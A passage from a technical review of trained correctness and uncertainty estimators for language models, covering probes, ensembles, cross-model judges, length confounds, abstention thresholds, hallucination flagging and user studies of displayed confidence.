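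Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on 3,999 mathematics problems from MATH and tested them on 145 harder contest problems, with four attempts at each. For Qwen3-8B without further training, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894 and an ECE of 0.083. The best alternatives, based on token probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.752 and an ECE of 0.270. They repeated the test on a version of Qwen3-8B they had trained by reinforcement learning to state calibrated confidence. The probe again ranked answers better (AUROC 0.929 against 0.865), but it was less well calibrated than the stated confidence after rescaling (ECE 0.143 against 0.125).

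The reported interval for this difference in ECE is 0.009 to 0.074, centred on 0.040, which doesn't match the 0.018 between the two printed values. The probe has the higher ECE on either figure. If a model already states its confidence well, a probe may still be better at finding wrong answers but worse at estimating the probability that an answer is correct.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that frozen features are usually not enough for an estimate that transfers. Sarfati and colleagues' good AUROCs are a counterexample, since their probes were trained on frozen models. The two results may not conflict, because Kapoor and colleagues used only the last layer, while Sarfati and colleagues chose a middle layer on held-out data and read it just before the final answer. Sarfati and colleagues also tested a smaller shift, from one kind of mathematics problem to a harder kind rather than from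 multiple choice to open-ended answers. Chuang and colleagues' hidden-state classifier did little better than guessing after a larger shift, from question answering to summaries.

Training can also improve calibration while worsening ranking. Wang and colleagues' supervised training improved calibration on general questions but worsened ranking, so neither measure can replace the other on new data. Shelmanov and colleagues' transfer results for topics and languages, and Obeso and colleagues' for medicine and mathematics, cover only ranking.

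### Combining untrained signals

Another way to use graded answers is to train a simple classifier, such as a logistic regression, to weight and combine several existing confidence signals. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) tested how well such combinations, or ensembles, hold up. The signals include the agreement among ten sampled answers, token probabilities, and the model's own judgement of its answer. The study used four closed models, two from Google's Gemini 2.5 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-4o family, so hidden states and attention weights were not available.

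When training and test answers came from the same data, the ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single signal in 30 of 32 combinations of model and dataset, and its ECE never exceeded 0.06. Logistic regression, which has far fewer parameters to fit, often needed only 100 to 200 graded answers to reach its best performance, compared with about a thousand in Kapoor and colleagues' experiments. However, computing the signals requires generating ten more answers for each answer assessed.

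Chauhan and colleagues trained their ensemble on one dataset and tested it on a related one. They paired two sets of mathematics problems, two sets of factual questions, two kinds of programming problem, and two sets of long answers, one about rivers and one about edible mushrooms. The ensemble beat the best single signal in 23 of 28 cases, tied in two, and did worse in three, by 0.01 or 0.02 AUROC. Its AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than that of an ensemble trained on the test dataset itself, and in 13 cases it was no lower.

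The comparison uses the single signal that performed best on the test data. Nobody can choose a signal that way in practice, so the ensemble's real advantage may be larger. But the comparison also uses the best of four ways of combining the signals in each case, which favours the ensemble.

The main limit is that each pair of training and test datasets stays within one kind of task, so an ensemble trained on mathematics problems was tested only on other mathematics problems. Chauhan and colleagues did not test transfer from mathematics to factual questions, or from one language model to another, and warn that performance could drop much more in those cases. They also compared transfer using AUROC, so the low ECE they found on familiar data may not carry over to new data, where a different base rate of correct answers would be enough to raise it.

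### Designing a test before deployment

These studies suggest what to test, but they can't establish how an estimator will behave on a team's own questions. Suppose an insurer wants to show customers a correctness estimate beside its assistant's answers, in English and German, and has an estimator trained on English trivia. The subject and answer length will differ from the training data, as will the language for German-speaking customers. If the team tests all three changes at once and the estimator fails, it won't know which change caused the failure.

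A team deploying an assistant should collect real customer questions, have the assistant answer them with the same prompt it will use in service, and group the answers, for example by language and length. If the assistant is right 85% of the time, six groups of 100 answers will contain about 90 mistakes in total, or about 15 per group. If the true AUROC is 0.80, its standard error is then about 0.02 to 0.03 over all the answers but 0.05 to 0.07 within a single group, so the team can detect a large drop in AUROC within a group but not a small one. A team that needs more precision should grade more answers from the groups where the assistant is weakest, since they contain more mistakes, and adjust for the extra answers when it computes overall accuracy.

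The labels also need checking in each group. A person who knows the policies should grade a sample, and the team should use a model as grader only where it agrees with that person. Chauhan and colleagues compared a model's grades with people's on short English answers. Two people graded 400 answers without seeing the model's grades, and agreed with the model on 98.8% and 96.2%, about as often as they agreed with each other (97.5%). Agreement may be lower on long German answers. The team should also avoid relying on the grader that produced the training labels, because an estimator that has learned that grader's mistakes will look better than it is.

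An AUROC or ECE is hard to interpret without a baseline. The team should compute the same measures for a constant estimate equal to the assistant's accuracy, for an easily computed untrained signal such as the average uncertainty over next tokens, and for the length of the answer. The untrained signal is a useful baseline because two trained methods did worse than it on the Chinese biographies. If the test includes several answers to the same question, the team should compute error bars by resampling whole questions, as Sarfati and colleagues did, because such answers tend to be right or wrong together.

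ECE is a poor measure of calibration within a group of 100 answers, because chance alone makes it large in such a small sample. Comparing the group's average estimate with the share of its answers that are correct is more stable. At 85% accuracy, that share has a standard error of about four points. If the estimator averages 60% on German answers and 85% of them are correct, the gap is too large for the small sample to explain, so calibration has shifted. This check can miss estimates that are too high for some answers and too low for others, so the team should still compute the ECE over all 600.

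Shelmanov and colleagues' experiment with varied training data is also worth imitating. If the insurer adds its own graded answers to the training set, it can leave out one type of policy at a time, train on the rest and test on the missing one. The results indicate how well the estimator would do on a new type of policy next year. An ordinary random split can't show this because it puts every type into both training and test. The team should look at the worst result as well as the average.

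If the AUROC holds up in a group but the average estimate is too high or too low, the team can fit a constant shift on half of that group's graded answers and check it on the other half, without retraining. If the AUROC falls to the level of the untrained signal, rescaling will not help. The team needs to add graded answers from that group to the training data and should use the untrained signal there until it does. The team should also keep grading perhaps a hundred recent answers each month and compare their accuracy with the average estimate, because a new version of the assistant or a new mix of questions can change the base rate.

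## What the estimator learns, and whether it must be the same model

An estimator that works on new questions must have learned something general from the graded answers it was trained on, but we can't tell what from its scores. It may have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, it may check each answer against its own knowledge, or it may use a signal that only the answering model has, such as an internal trace of whether the model recalled a fact or guessed.

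Kapoor and colleagues use the example of a friend, Alice, who dabbles in many languages, to illustrate the difference between recognising hard questions and checking answers. A listener with a record of how often Alice makes mistakes in each language can recognise the language by its sound and look up her error rate, without understanding what she says. Learning the languages would take much longer, but the listener could then catch particular mistakes. A private signal would be like Alice's own sense that she was struggling to find a word.

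These explanations predict different results if researchers change the training answers or the model that judges them.

| What the estimator uses | Training on wrong answers in place of the real ones | Letting another model judge the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the question | No change | No change |
| The judging model's knowledge | Score falls | Score rises if the other model knows more |
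| A signal private to the answering model | Score falls, unless the signal appears before the answer | Score falls |

### Replacing the model's answers

Kapoor and colleagues kept the questions and correctness labels in the training data but replaced the model's answers with incorrect options. If the model had correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia, the example might now pair "Sydney" with the label "correct". Since the label no longer depends on the answer shown, an estimator trained on this data can only learn which questions the model tends to get right.

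They trained LoRA + Prompt on this altered data for three chat models. The resulting estimator did about as well as Probe, which leaves the model frozen, but much worse than LoRA + Prompt trained on the real answers. Question difficulty therefore accounts for a good part of the performance, and the adapters also learn from how well the answer matches the question. The test may slightly underestimate the role of difficulty, because the estimator was trained only on wrong answers and then tested on real ones, many of which were right.

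Kapoor and colleagues also trained classifiers on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to summarise a text's meaning. Embeddings from sBERT, an open model, and from OpenAI were both competitive with Probe at predicting which open-ended answers LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B got right. These embeddings are computed from the text alone, without the answering model's internal states, so Probe was probably using information that any reader could get from the text. Probe reads only the last layer, however, and middle layers may contain more information.

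*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) separated the sources of information more finely. It trained Qwen3-8B with adapters to predict whether eight models had answered MMLU questions correctly. Shown only the question, Qwen3-8B was right about 72% of the time. Adding the letter of the chosen option raised its accuracy to 79%, and adding the full response, which averaged 198 tokens, raised it further. The last gain comes from how the answering model words its response, since a phrase such as "I believe" can signal doubt that the letter alone doesn't show. The three explanations leave out this source of information, which any reader can see.

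What makes a question look hard seems to depend on the task. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) reduced questions to their names and other nouns. These words alone were enough to achieve a substantial part of the performance in predicting correctness on factual questions and on the competition problems in MATH, but not on GSM1K, a set of school word problems whose difficulty depends on their structure.

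### When one model judges another

Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B reached a higher AUROC on LLaMA-2 7B's answers than LLaMA-2 7B did, and that Mistral models were often better judges of LLaMA answers. If private signals mattered most, LLaMA-2 7B would be the best judge of its own answers. The result fits the idea that the estimator checks answers against its own knowledge, because Mistral 7B is the stronger model, as its better results on the LeetCode problems indicate.

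Obeso and colleagues ran a larger comparison using their detectors of fabricated entities. They trained a detector with adapters on each of five models, using that model's own answers, and tested every detector on the answers of all five. A detector's AUROC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text, so detection depended little on which model wrote the answer.

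Detectors built on larger models did better on every model's text, so the best detector for a small model's text was not the one built on that model. Obeso and colleagues caution that, with the same LoRA settings, larger models also have more adapter parameters, which may explain part of their lead. The amount of training data may also contribute. Their standard setup used 8,000 long answers from each of the two Llama models and 2,000 from each of the others, which would have given the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, four times as many as Mistral Small 24B.

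Every detector also did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model can state true facts that a smaller detector model doesn't know, so the detector can't tell them from made-up claims. This pattern would be expected if the detectors check answers, but not if they only judge difficulty. However, all five detectors learned from labels produced in the same way, so any systematic labelling mistakes would carry over between models and make the transfer look slightly better than it is.

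Xiao and colleagues trained two models of about the same size, Llama-3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to judge both models' answers to MMLU questions. Qwen was the better judge of both sets, including Llama's own answers. Qwen also answered more of the questions correctly, with an accuracy of 83.5% on MMLU against Llama's 78.3%.

They then hid the answers and trained each model to predict, from the question alone, whether an answer would be correct. Qwen's knowledge of the right answer should help it less here. Neither model had an advantage in predicting itself, with reported accuracies of 77.6% for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen. This is weak evidence, because Llama gets about 78% of the questions right and Qwen about 84%, so always predicting success would score at least as well. Comparing accuracies at this level could easily miss a small private signal.

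In their next experiment, they trained one shared estimator, a version of Qwen3-8B, on graded answers from eight models, and told it which model wrote each answer. For comparison, they trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B, each on the answers of a single model. The table shows results on MMLU.

| Model that wrote the answers | AUROC, own estimator | AUROC, shared estimator | ECE, own estimator | ECE, shared estimator |
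|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.857 | 0.890 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.811 | 0.865 | 0.037 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.835 | 0.867 | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| Phi-3-mini (not in the shared training data) | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B (not in the shared training data) | 0.876 | 0.877 | 0.022 | 0.029 |

The shared estimator ranked answers better than Qwen3-8B did after training only on Qwen3-8B's own answers. It also matched or beat the separate estimators for two models whose answers it had not trained on. Part of its advantage probably came from having more data, since it trained on as many examples as the eight separate estimators combined. In a version given only the question, the chosen letter and the answering model's name, removing the name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, so knowing which model had answered added little.

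The shared estimator transferred less well to new questions than to new models. On trivia questions it still ranked answers well, but its ECE rose to 0.105. Xiao and colleagues reduced this error by rescaling the estimator's output.

### Whether models have private knowledge of their errors

Kapoor and colleagues present their result as a challenge to Kadavath and colleagues, whom they read as suggesting that models are best at evaluating their own answers. Kadavath and colleagues' evidence is more modest than that claim. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training text, and trained each to produce P(IK), an estimate made from the question alone.

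Models A and B often got the same trivia questions right, so Kadavath and colleagues looked at the questions that only one of them answered correctly. There were 650 that only A got right and 826 that only B got right.

| Average P(IK) | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model was more confident on the questions it got right, so its P(IK) reflects something beyond general difficulty, but the difference was only about six points. When each model was also trained on the other's results, only B had an advantage in predicting its own success. For predicting B's success, training B gave an AUROC of 0.872 and training A gave 0.846. For predicting A's success, both reached 0.863.

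They also report that models tend to find their own samples more plausible, which would make a model a worse judge of its own answers. That finding concerns answers the model has already written, whereas P(IK) is estimated without an answer, so both findings can be true.

Ashuach and colleagues give a reason why ordinary tests could miss private knowledge. They trained linear classifiers to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using the hidden states that either the target or another model produced for the question. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. On the full test sets, the target's own hidden states generally gave no advantage, except for Gemma on factual questions.

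The difficulty is that any two of these models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. If a classifier could tell perfectly from Llama's hidden states whether Llama would answer correctly, its predictions would also be correct for Qwen on about 80% of the questions, without any information about Qwen. Llama's private signal about its own correctness, if it has one, would therefore also help predict Qwen's.

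Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained on all the questions but tested only on those where exactly one of the two models was right. On factual questions, the target's own hidden states now did better than the other model's for all three targets, and the gains were statistically significant. On mathematics they still gave no advantage. The factual gains appeared between about a quarter and two-fifths of the way up the model and grew with depth. Ashuach and colleagues interpret this as reflecting how the model retrieves facts from memory. They suggest that the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure, which is the same for every model.

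The gains were small. In a version of the test that added Qwen3-32B, they were mostly 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. Ashuach and colleagues also express each gain as a share of the distance to a perfect score, which implies an AUROC of roughly 0.49 to 0.57 for the target's own hidden states, where 0.5 is chance. So even a classifier that reads one model's hidden states can barely predict from the question which of two similar models will get it right.

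The test also puts the other model at a disadvantage, because on these questions any private signal about its own success is misleading. The gain is evidence that model-specific signals exist, but it overstates how much they would help on a normal mix of questions, where the gain disappeared.

Researchers also debate whether models can predict their own behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who found that models trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than other models trained to predict that behaviour. Critics replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model is most similar to itself.

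*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a model must predict itself better than a nearly identical model could. Kadavath and colleagues and Ashuach and colleagues instead compared models that differed in training data or came from different developers, so the small advantages they found for self-prediction could be due to those differences.

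"Predicting its own errors" is therefore a misleading description of most of these estimators. An estimator with adapters mainly judges whether an answer is right, using the question, the wording of the answer and the judging model's knowledge. A more knowledgeable model can do this better than the model that wrote the answer. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) similarly argues that research on correctness estimates often conflates a model's knowledge of itself with its knowledge of the world. The description fits factual questions best, since hidden states contain some information specific to the model there, but even then the effect is small.

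### Answer length as a shortcut

Answer length may have helped Obeso and colleagues' heads on mathematics, and it could also explain some of the transfer between models. An estimator that relied on length would work on other models' answers too, because any model can detect the length of a text.

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in three reasoning models on four benchmarks. The number of generated tokens alone had an AUROC of 0.686. A method that fits a direction in the hidden states to labelled data scored 0.688. They then sorted the answers into ten groups by length, computed the AUROC within each group, and averaged the results.

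| AUROC, average over three models | All answers | Answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Method fitted to labelled data | 0.688 | 0.633 |
| Average uncertainty over next tokens | 0.673 | 0.658 |

Once length was controlled, the untrained signal outperformed the supervised one. The supervised method learns from contrasts between honest and dishonest text rather than from a model's own graded answers, so the estimators in this report may not drop by the same amount. Controlling for length is still a relevant test for them, and it's easy to add to any evaluation.

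Length can be an even stronger signal when the questions vary widely in difficulty. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 for length alone on 500 MATH problems, across eight models. The average was nearly the same for models trained to reason and models that weren't. On questions from another domain, the AUROC of length fell by 0.079 to 0.220 for all eight models, while a trained probe got worse for six of them. An estimator that depends on length is therefore likely to do worse when the type of question changes.

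*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) finds no consistent relationship between the estimators' scores and response length, even though one model's error rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of its responses to 85% in the longest.

### Scoring closed models and reusing labels

Users can't attach an uncertainty head to a closed model, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that an open model could judge its answers instead. A team would collect answers from the closed model, grade them, and train adapters on the open model to judge the text. This takes more compute than a head on the answering model, since the open model has to process every answer, but the extra compute is modest. Xiao and colleagues' shared estimator took about 0.125 seconds per answer, or 7.3 minutes for 3,511 answers.

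However, Kapoor, Obeso, Xiao and their colleagues tested only models with open weights in these cross-model studies. The strongest closed models know far more than an open model with eight billion parameters, and Obeso and colleagues' results suggest that a judge of that size would have particular trouble with true statements about obscure subjects. A judge can still be useful when it knows less than the model it judges. The shared estimator reached an AUROC of 0.849 on Llama-3 70B's answers, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own untrained yes-or-no judgement. But a team should use the most knowledgeable open model it can afford to run.

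A judge from another developer may also share the closed model's mistakes. If both models learned the same popular misconception, checking the answer against the judge's knowledge will confirm the error. The high agreement between models in Ashuach and colleagues' tests makes this plausible, so a good average score on another model's answers doesn't make the judge an independent check.

Labels are easier to reuse, because whether a date in a text is wrong doesn't depend on which model reads the text. A team can therefore use one model's graded answers to train an estimator on another. When Obeso and colleagues tested this with Mistral Small 24B, a detector trained on labelled answers from Llama 3.1 8B came within 0.02 AUROC of one trained on Mistral's own answers. Labelling a long answer costs about $0.70, so reusing 2,000 labelled answers would save about $1,400.

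Reuse could help most with strong models, because weaker models can supply the wrong answers that strong ones rarely produce. The team would still need some of the strong model's own graded answers to rescale the estimates.

Estimators such as P(IK), which see only the question, can't be reused in the same way, because their labels record whether one particular model succeeded, and another model may fail on the same question.

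A team that can't train a model can put graded answers into the prompt instead. For each new answer, Xiao and colleagues retrieved the five most similar graded examples and showed them to the judge before asking for the percentage chance that the answer was correct. With Qwen3-32B judging Gemma 3 27B, this raised the AUROC from 0.725 to 0.796 and lowered the ECE from 0.166 to 0.119. The trained estimator did better, with an AUROC of 0.865 and an ECE of 0.029, and prompting with examples took about 20 times as long per answer. The examples didn't help when the smaller Qwen3-8B was the judge.

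## Acting on the estimate: thresholds, abstaining and showing it to people

A system can use a correctness estimate to withhold answers that are probably wrong, or it can display the estimate and leave the decision to the user. Withholding requires a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer costs 4, and "I don't know" scores 0. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, giving it earns on average

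$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.8. An answer with a probability of 0.9 gains half a point on average, and one with a probability of 0.7 loses half a point. More generally, if a right answer gains $G$, a wrong one costs $C$ and abstaining costs $A$, the system should answer when

$$p > \frac{C - A}{G + C}$$

Abstaining often costs something. If an insurer's assistant passes every question it declines to a human agent, at a cost of 0.5 per question, the threshold for answering falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

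Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, cites Chow's 1970 work for this kind of rule. A benchmark that reports only accuracy sets both costs to 0, which makes the threshold 0, so even a wild guess scores at least as well as abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that such scoring rewards unwarranted guessing.

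The rule compares the estimate with a fixed threshold, so it needs calibrated probabilities. Suppose an estimator assigns a probability of 0.9 to 200 answers, but only 140 are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, a system with a threshold of 0.8 gives all 200 answers and scores 140 − 4 × 60 = −100. Abstaining every time would have scored 0.

An estimator that only ranks answers well supports a different rule, such as "answer the best half". This is enough when something else fixes the number of answers, for example when staff have time to check 500 answers out of 1,000 and want to start with the most doubtful. But the ranking can't show whether the best half is worth giving. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −4 and abstaining scores 0. If 85% of the best 500 answers are correct, giving them scores 125 in total. If 70% are correct, it scores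 −250.

Terven and colleagues measured the effect of rescaling. Qwen3-14B answered 2,000 trivia questions, and a filter showed an answer only if the estimate for it exceeded a threshold τ of 0.65 or 0.85. Each right answer shown scored 1 − τ and each wrong one −τ, so showing an answer raises the expected score only if its probability of being right is above τ. The table gives averages over the two thresholds. NQ-Open is a different set of factual questions.

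| Filter | Trivia questions answered | Wrong among those | Score per trivia question | Score per NQ-Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained yes-or-no estimate | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | −0.229 |
| Same estimate, rescaled | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained adapter, rescaled | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

Rescaling the untrained estimate on 500 graded answers turned a loss into a gain on trivia questions, because the system stopped giving too many bad answers. The ranking stayed the same, though, and the rescaled estimate rarely exceeded 0.85, so a filter at that threshold showed only two of the 2,000 answers. The trained adapter ranked answers better, which let the filter show 21% of them at the same threshold, and 11% of those were wrong.

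On NQ-Open, every filter scored worse than always abstaining. Terven and colleagues had fitted the rescaling on trivia questions and did not refit it. With the trained adapter, 43% of the answers shown were wrong, whereas a calibrated filter would keep this below 35% at the lower threshold and below 15% at the higher one. Part of the problem was the exact-match grading, which marks some right answers as wrong. After they corrected the human-reviewed grades, the score rose to −0.004, too close to zero to show a gain or a loss.

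Moon found a similar weakness in the untrained true-or-false estimates of small open models. The threshold for answering was 0.75, so a wrong answer lost 3 points. When the estimates were rescaled on trivia questions, the models answered 29% of the questions in PopQA, a set that ranges from popular to obscure subjects, and scored worse than if they had always abstained. When the estimates were rescaled on PopQA and tested on the trivia questions, they were too cautious.

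Moon also tested how many graded answers the rescaling needs, using the open model OLMo 3 7B at the same threshold. The raw estimate lost 0.887 points per question. Rescaling on 100 graded answers reduced the loss to 0.042, while 200 answers produced a gain of 0.023 and all 2,540 a gain of 0.036. A few hundred graded answers gave most of the benefit, provided they came from the right kind of question.

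### Telling the model the threshold

A simpler approach would be to put the threshold in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the scoring rule in the prompt. Moon reports that four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than if they had always abstained.

Moon tested the idea on 12 versions of four open models with three to eight billion parameters. A model that follows the rule should abstain more often as the threshold rises, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the average abstention rate by 5.5 percentage points. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than a point, so the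 wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than the threshold did.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also reports that the wording of the prompt strongly affects how often models abstain. A prompt that worked for GPT-4o hardly worked for Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. With 13 of 20 paraphrases of that prompt, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

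Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, a threshold not used in training, the model answered only 17% of questions, compared with 31% at 0.5. Asking it to reply in a few words raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%.

A safer design computes the estimate first and has an ordinary program compare it with the threshold. Raising the threshold can then never increase the number of answers. If wrong answers or abstentions become more or less harmful, the threshold can be changed without a new prompt or more training. The estimate still has to be calibrated on the kind of question users ask.

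### How the error rate changes what a flag means

Obeso and colleagues' best heads for flagging parts of a text catch about 70% of fabricated entities when they wrongly flag 10% of the correct ones. At those rates, the share of flags that are right depends on how often the language model makes things up.

| Among 1,000 entities | 100 fabricated | 300 fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated and flagged | 70 | 210 |
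| Correct but flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Share of flags that are right | 44% | 75% |
| Share of unflagged entities that are fabricated | 3.6% | 12.5% |

With recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and a share $\pi$ of fabricated entities, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The same detector therefore looks worse on a better language model. If 75% of its flags are correct on text with many errors, and the team then switches to a model that makes a third as many, more than half of the flags will be false alarms. The share of correct flags can also fall between testing and use. Obeso and colleagues' long-answer prompts asked for as many names, numbers and dates as possible, which probably produces more fabrications than ordinary requests do.

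Whether the flags are worth showing again depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With 100 fabricated entities, the detector raises 90 false alarms to catch 70 errors, so the flags are worthwhile if missing a fabricated entity does at least 1.3 times as much harm as flagging a correct one. With 300 fabricated entities, a third as much harm is enough. Someone checking a legal reference will usually find the flags worthwhile in both cases, but someone reading for pleasure may not.

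False alarms also add up within an answer. If an answer contains 20 correct entities and the detector wrongly flags each with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the chance of no flag at all is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. A system that withheld any answer with a flag would then withhold 88% of error-free answers with 20 entities. At that false alarm rate, the policy is impractical for long answers but could work for short ones.

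### Stopping an answer that looks fabricated

Obeso and colleagues tried this policy on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They used heads with adapters, trained with the strong KL penalty. When any token's score passed the threshold, the system stopped the answer and output a response like "I don't know".

Without monitoring, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 76% of the questions and got 28% of those right. With a threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19% and got 50% right. Lowering the threshold further made it attempt fewer questions but answer them more accurately. The table converts the published rates at a threshold of 0.5 into answers per 1,000 questions.

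| Model | Right, unmonitored | Wrong, unmonitored | Right, monitored | Wrong, monitored | Accuracy on attempts, monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 81 | 11 | 11 | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 212 | 549 | 96 | 95 | 50.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 55 | 240 | 29 | 47 | 37.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 544 | 21 | 71 | 23.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44 | 750 | 13 | 99 | 11.3% |

Monitoring removed 80 to 87% of the wrong answers, but also 46 to 71% of the right ones. Obeso and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucinations meaningfully means losing about half the correct answers, which they consider impractical for users who expect a system to be both accurate and helpful.

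Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the 70B model scores −337 per 1,000 questions without monitoring and about 0 with it. If a wrong answer loses four points, the scores are −1,984 and −284. Monitoring raises the score substantially in both cases, but with the larger penalty the system would still do better to decline every question, which scores 0, unless it used a stricter threshold.

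The last column also suggests that the scores are not calibrated on these questions. The system shows an answer only if no token scores above 0.5, so with calibrated scores, most of the answers it shows should be right. For four of the five models most were wrong, and for Qwen nearly nine in ten were. A change in error rate is a likely cause, as with the new subjects discussed earlier, since Qwen got 94.5% of its unmonitored attempts wrong. Fitting a constant shift on a sample of graded SimpleQA answers might fix part of this.

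### Showing the number to people

When a person makes the final decision, the estimate helps only if it changes what they do. To test whether it does, Kapoor and colleagues recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific and assigned about 20 to each version of the study. Participants answered 60 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the main versions, the screen highlighted Mistral 7B Instruct's answer and showed a confidence percentage, which came from the untrained yes-or-no question, a trained estimator, or a random number generator, depending on the version.

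An earlier version of the experiment used answers from GPT-3.5, from a set chosen so that the model did well in three subjects and badly in mathematics. Participants accepted almost all of them, which was reasonable given how often the model was right, but this meant a confidence score could change few of their decisions. The weaker Mistral model gave participants more reason to disagree.

People who saw the trained estimator's percentages agreed with the model more often when the percentage was high and less often when it was low. Those who saw random percentages mostly ignored them. Asking the model for its confidence without this training produced similar percentages for most answers, which gave people little to act on. But participants' average accuracy was about the same in all these versions. Kapoor and colleagues report that confidence scores mainly helped the weakest performers.

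This is encouraging evidence that people can tell an informative score from noise, but the evidence on accuracy is weak. If the scores within a group have a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between two groups of 20 has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the study could easily miss a real gain of five points. The finding about low performers depends on even fewer people, only five in the bottom quarter of each group.

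Some participants used the wrong threshold, which may also help explain why average accuracy changed little. These questions have four options and no penalty for a wrong answer, so participants should follow the model whenever its chance of being right is higher than their own. Someone who would otherwise guess has a 25% chance of being right, so they should accept an answer with 40% confidence. But one participant wrote that confidence below 50% made them "very skeptical", and another started to question the model below 45%. A third relied on the model whenever they had no idea, whatever the percentage, which is a better policy for hard questions.

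Kapoor and colleagues call the study preliminary and give three reasons for caution:

- Participants learned after each question whether they had been right, so they could work out how reliable the model was without any confidence score. Real users rarely get this feedback, so scores might matter more to them.
- MMLU questions are hard for non-experts. The largest differences were between having a model's help and having none, and people who trust their own knowledge might behave differently.
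- People often misread numerical probabilities, so another way of showing confidence might work better.

Later studies address parts of the same question, though they don't test a trained estimator. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then an explanation. The researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. If the AI was about as accurate on these questions, participants would have scored far higher by copying it. One overall accuracy figure was evidently not enough to make people rely on the AI, but the study had only about 27 participants, judging by its reported statistics.

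*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a larger experiment, with about 208 people. Participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, and their confidence varied more with the AI's certainty than with whether its advice was correct. The differences were small, at most 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. The same pattern appeared among participants who received no explanation, so the questions on which the AI was uncertain may have been harder for people as well. If the certainty itself did cause the difference, an overconfident estimate would make users overconfident too.

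People may not trust a system more when its stated confidence is higher. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites work by Xu and colleagues in which medium uncertainty values increased trust. It also argues that calibration measures alone are often not enough to judge the risk of over-reliance, and that researchers need to measure how people behave. A team that wants to display estimates would therefore need to compare users' final decisions with and without them, on questions where the team knows the right answer but the users don't.
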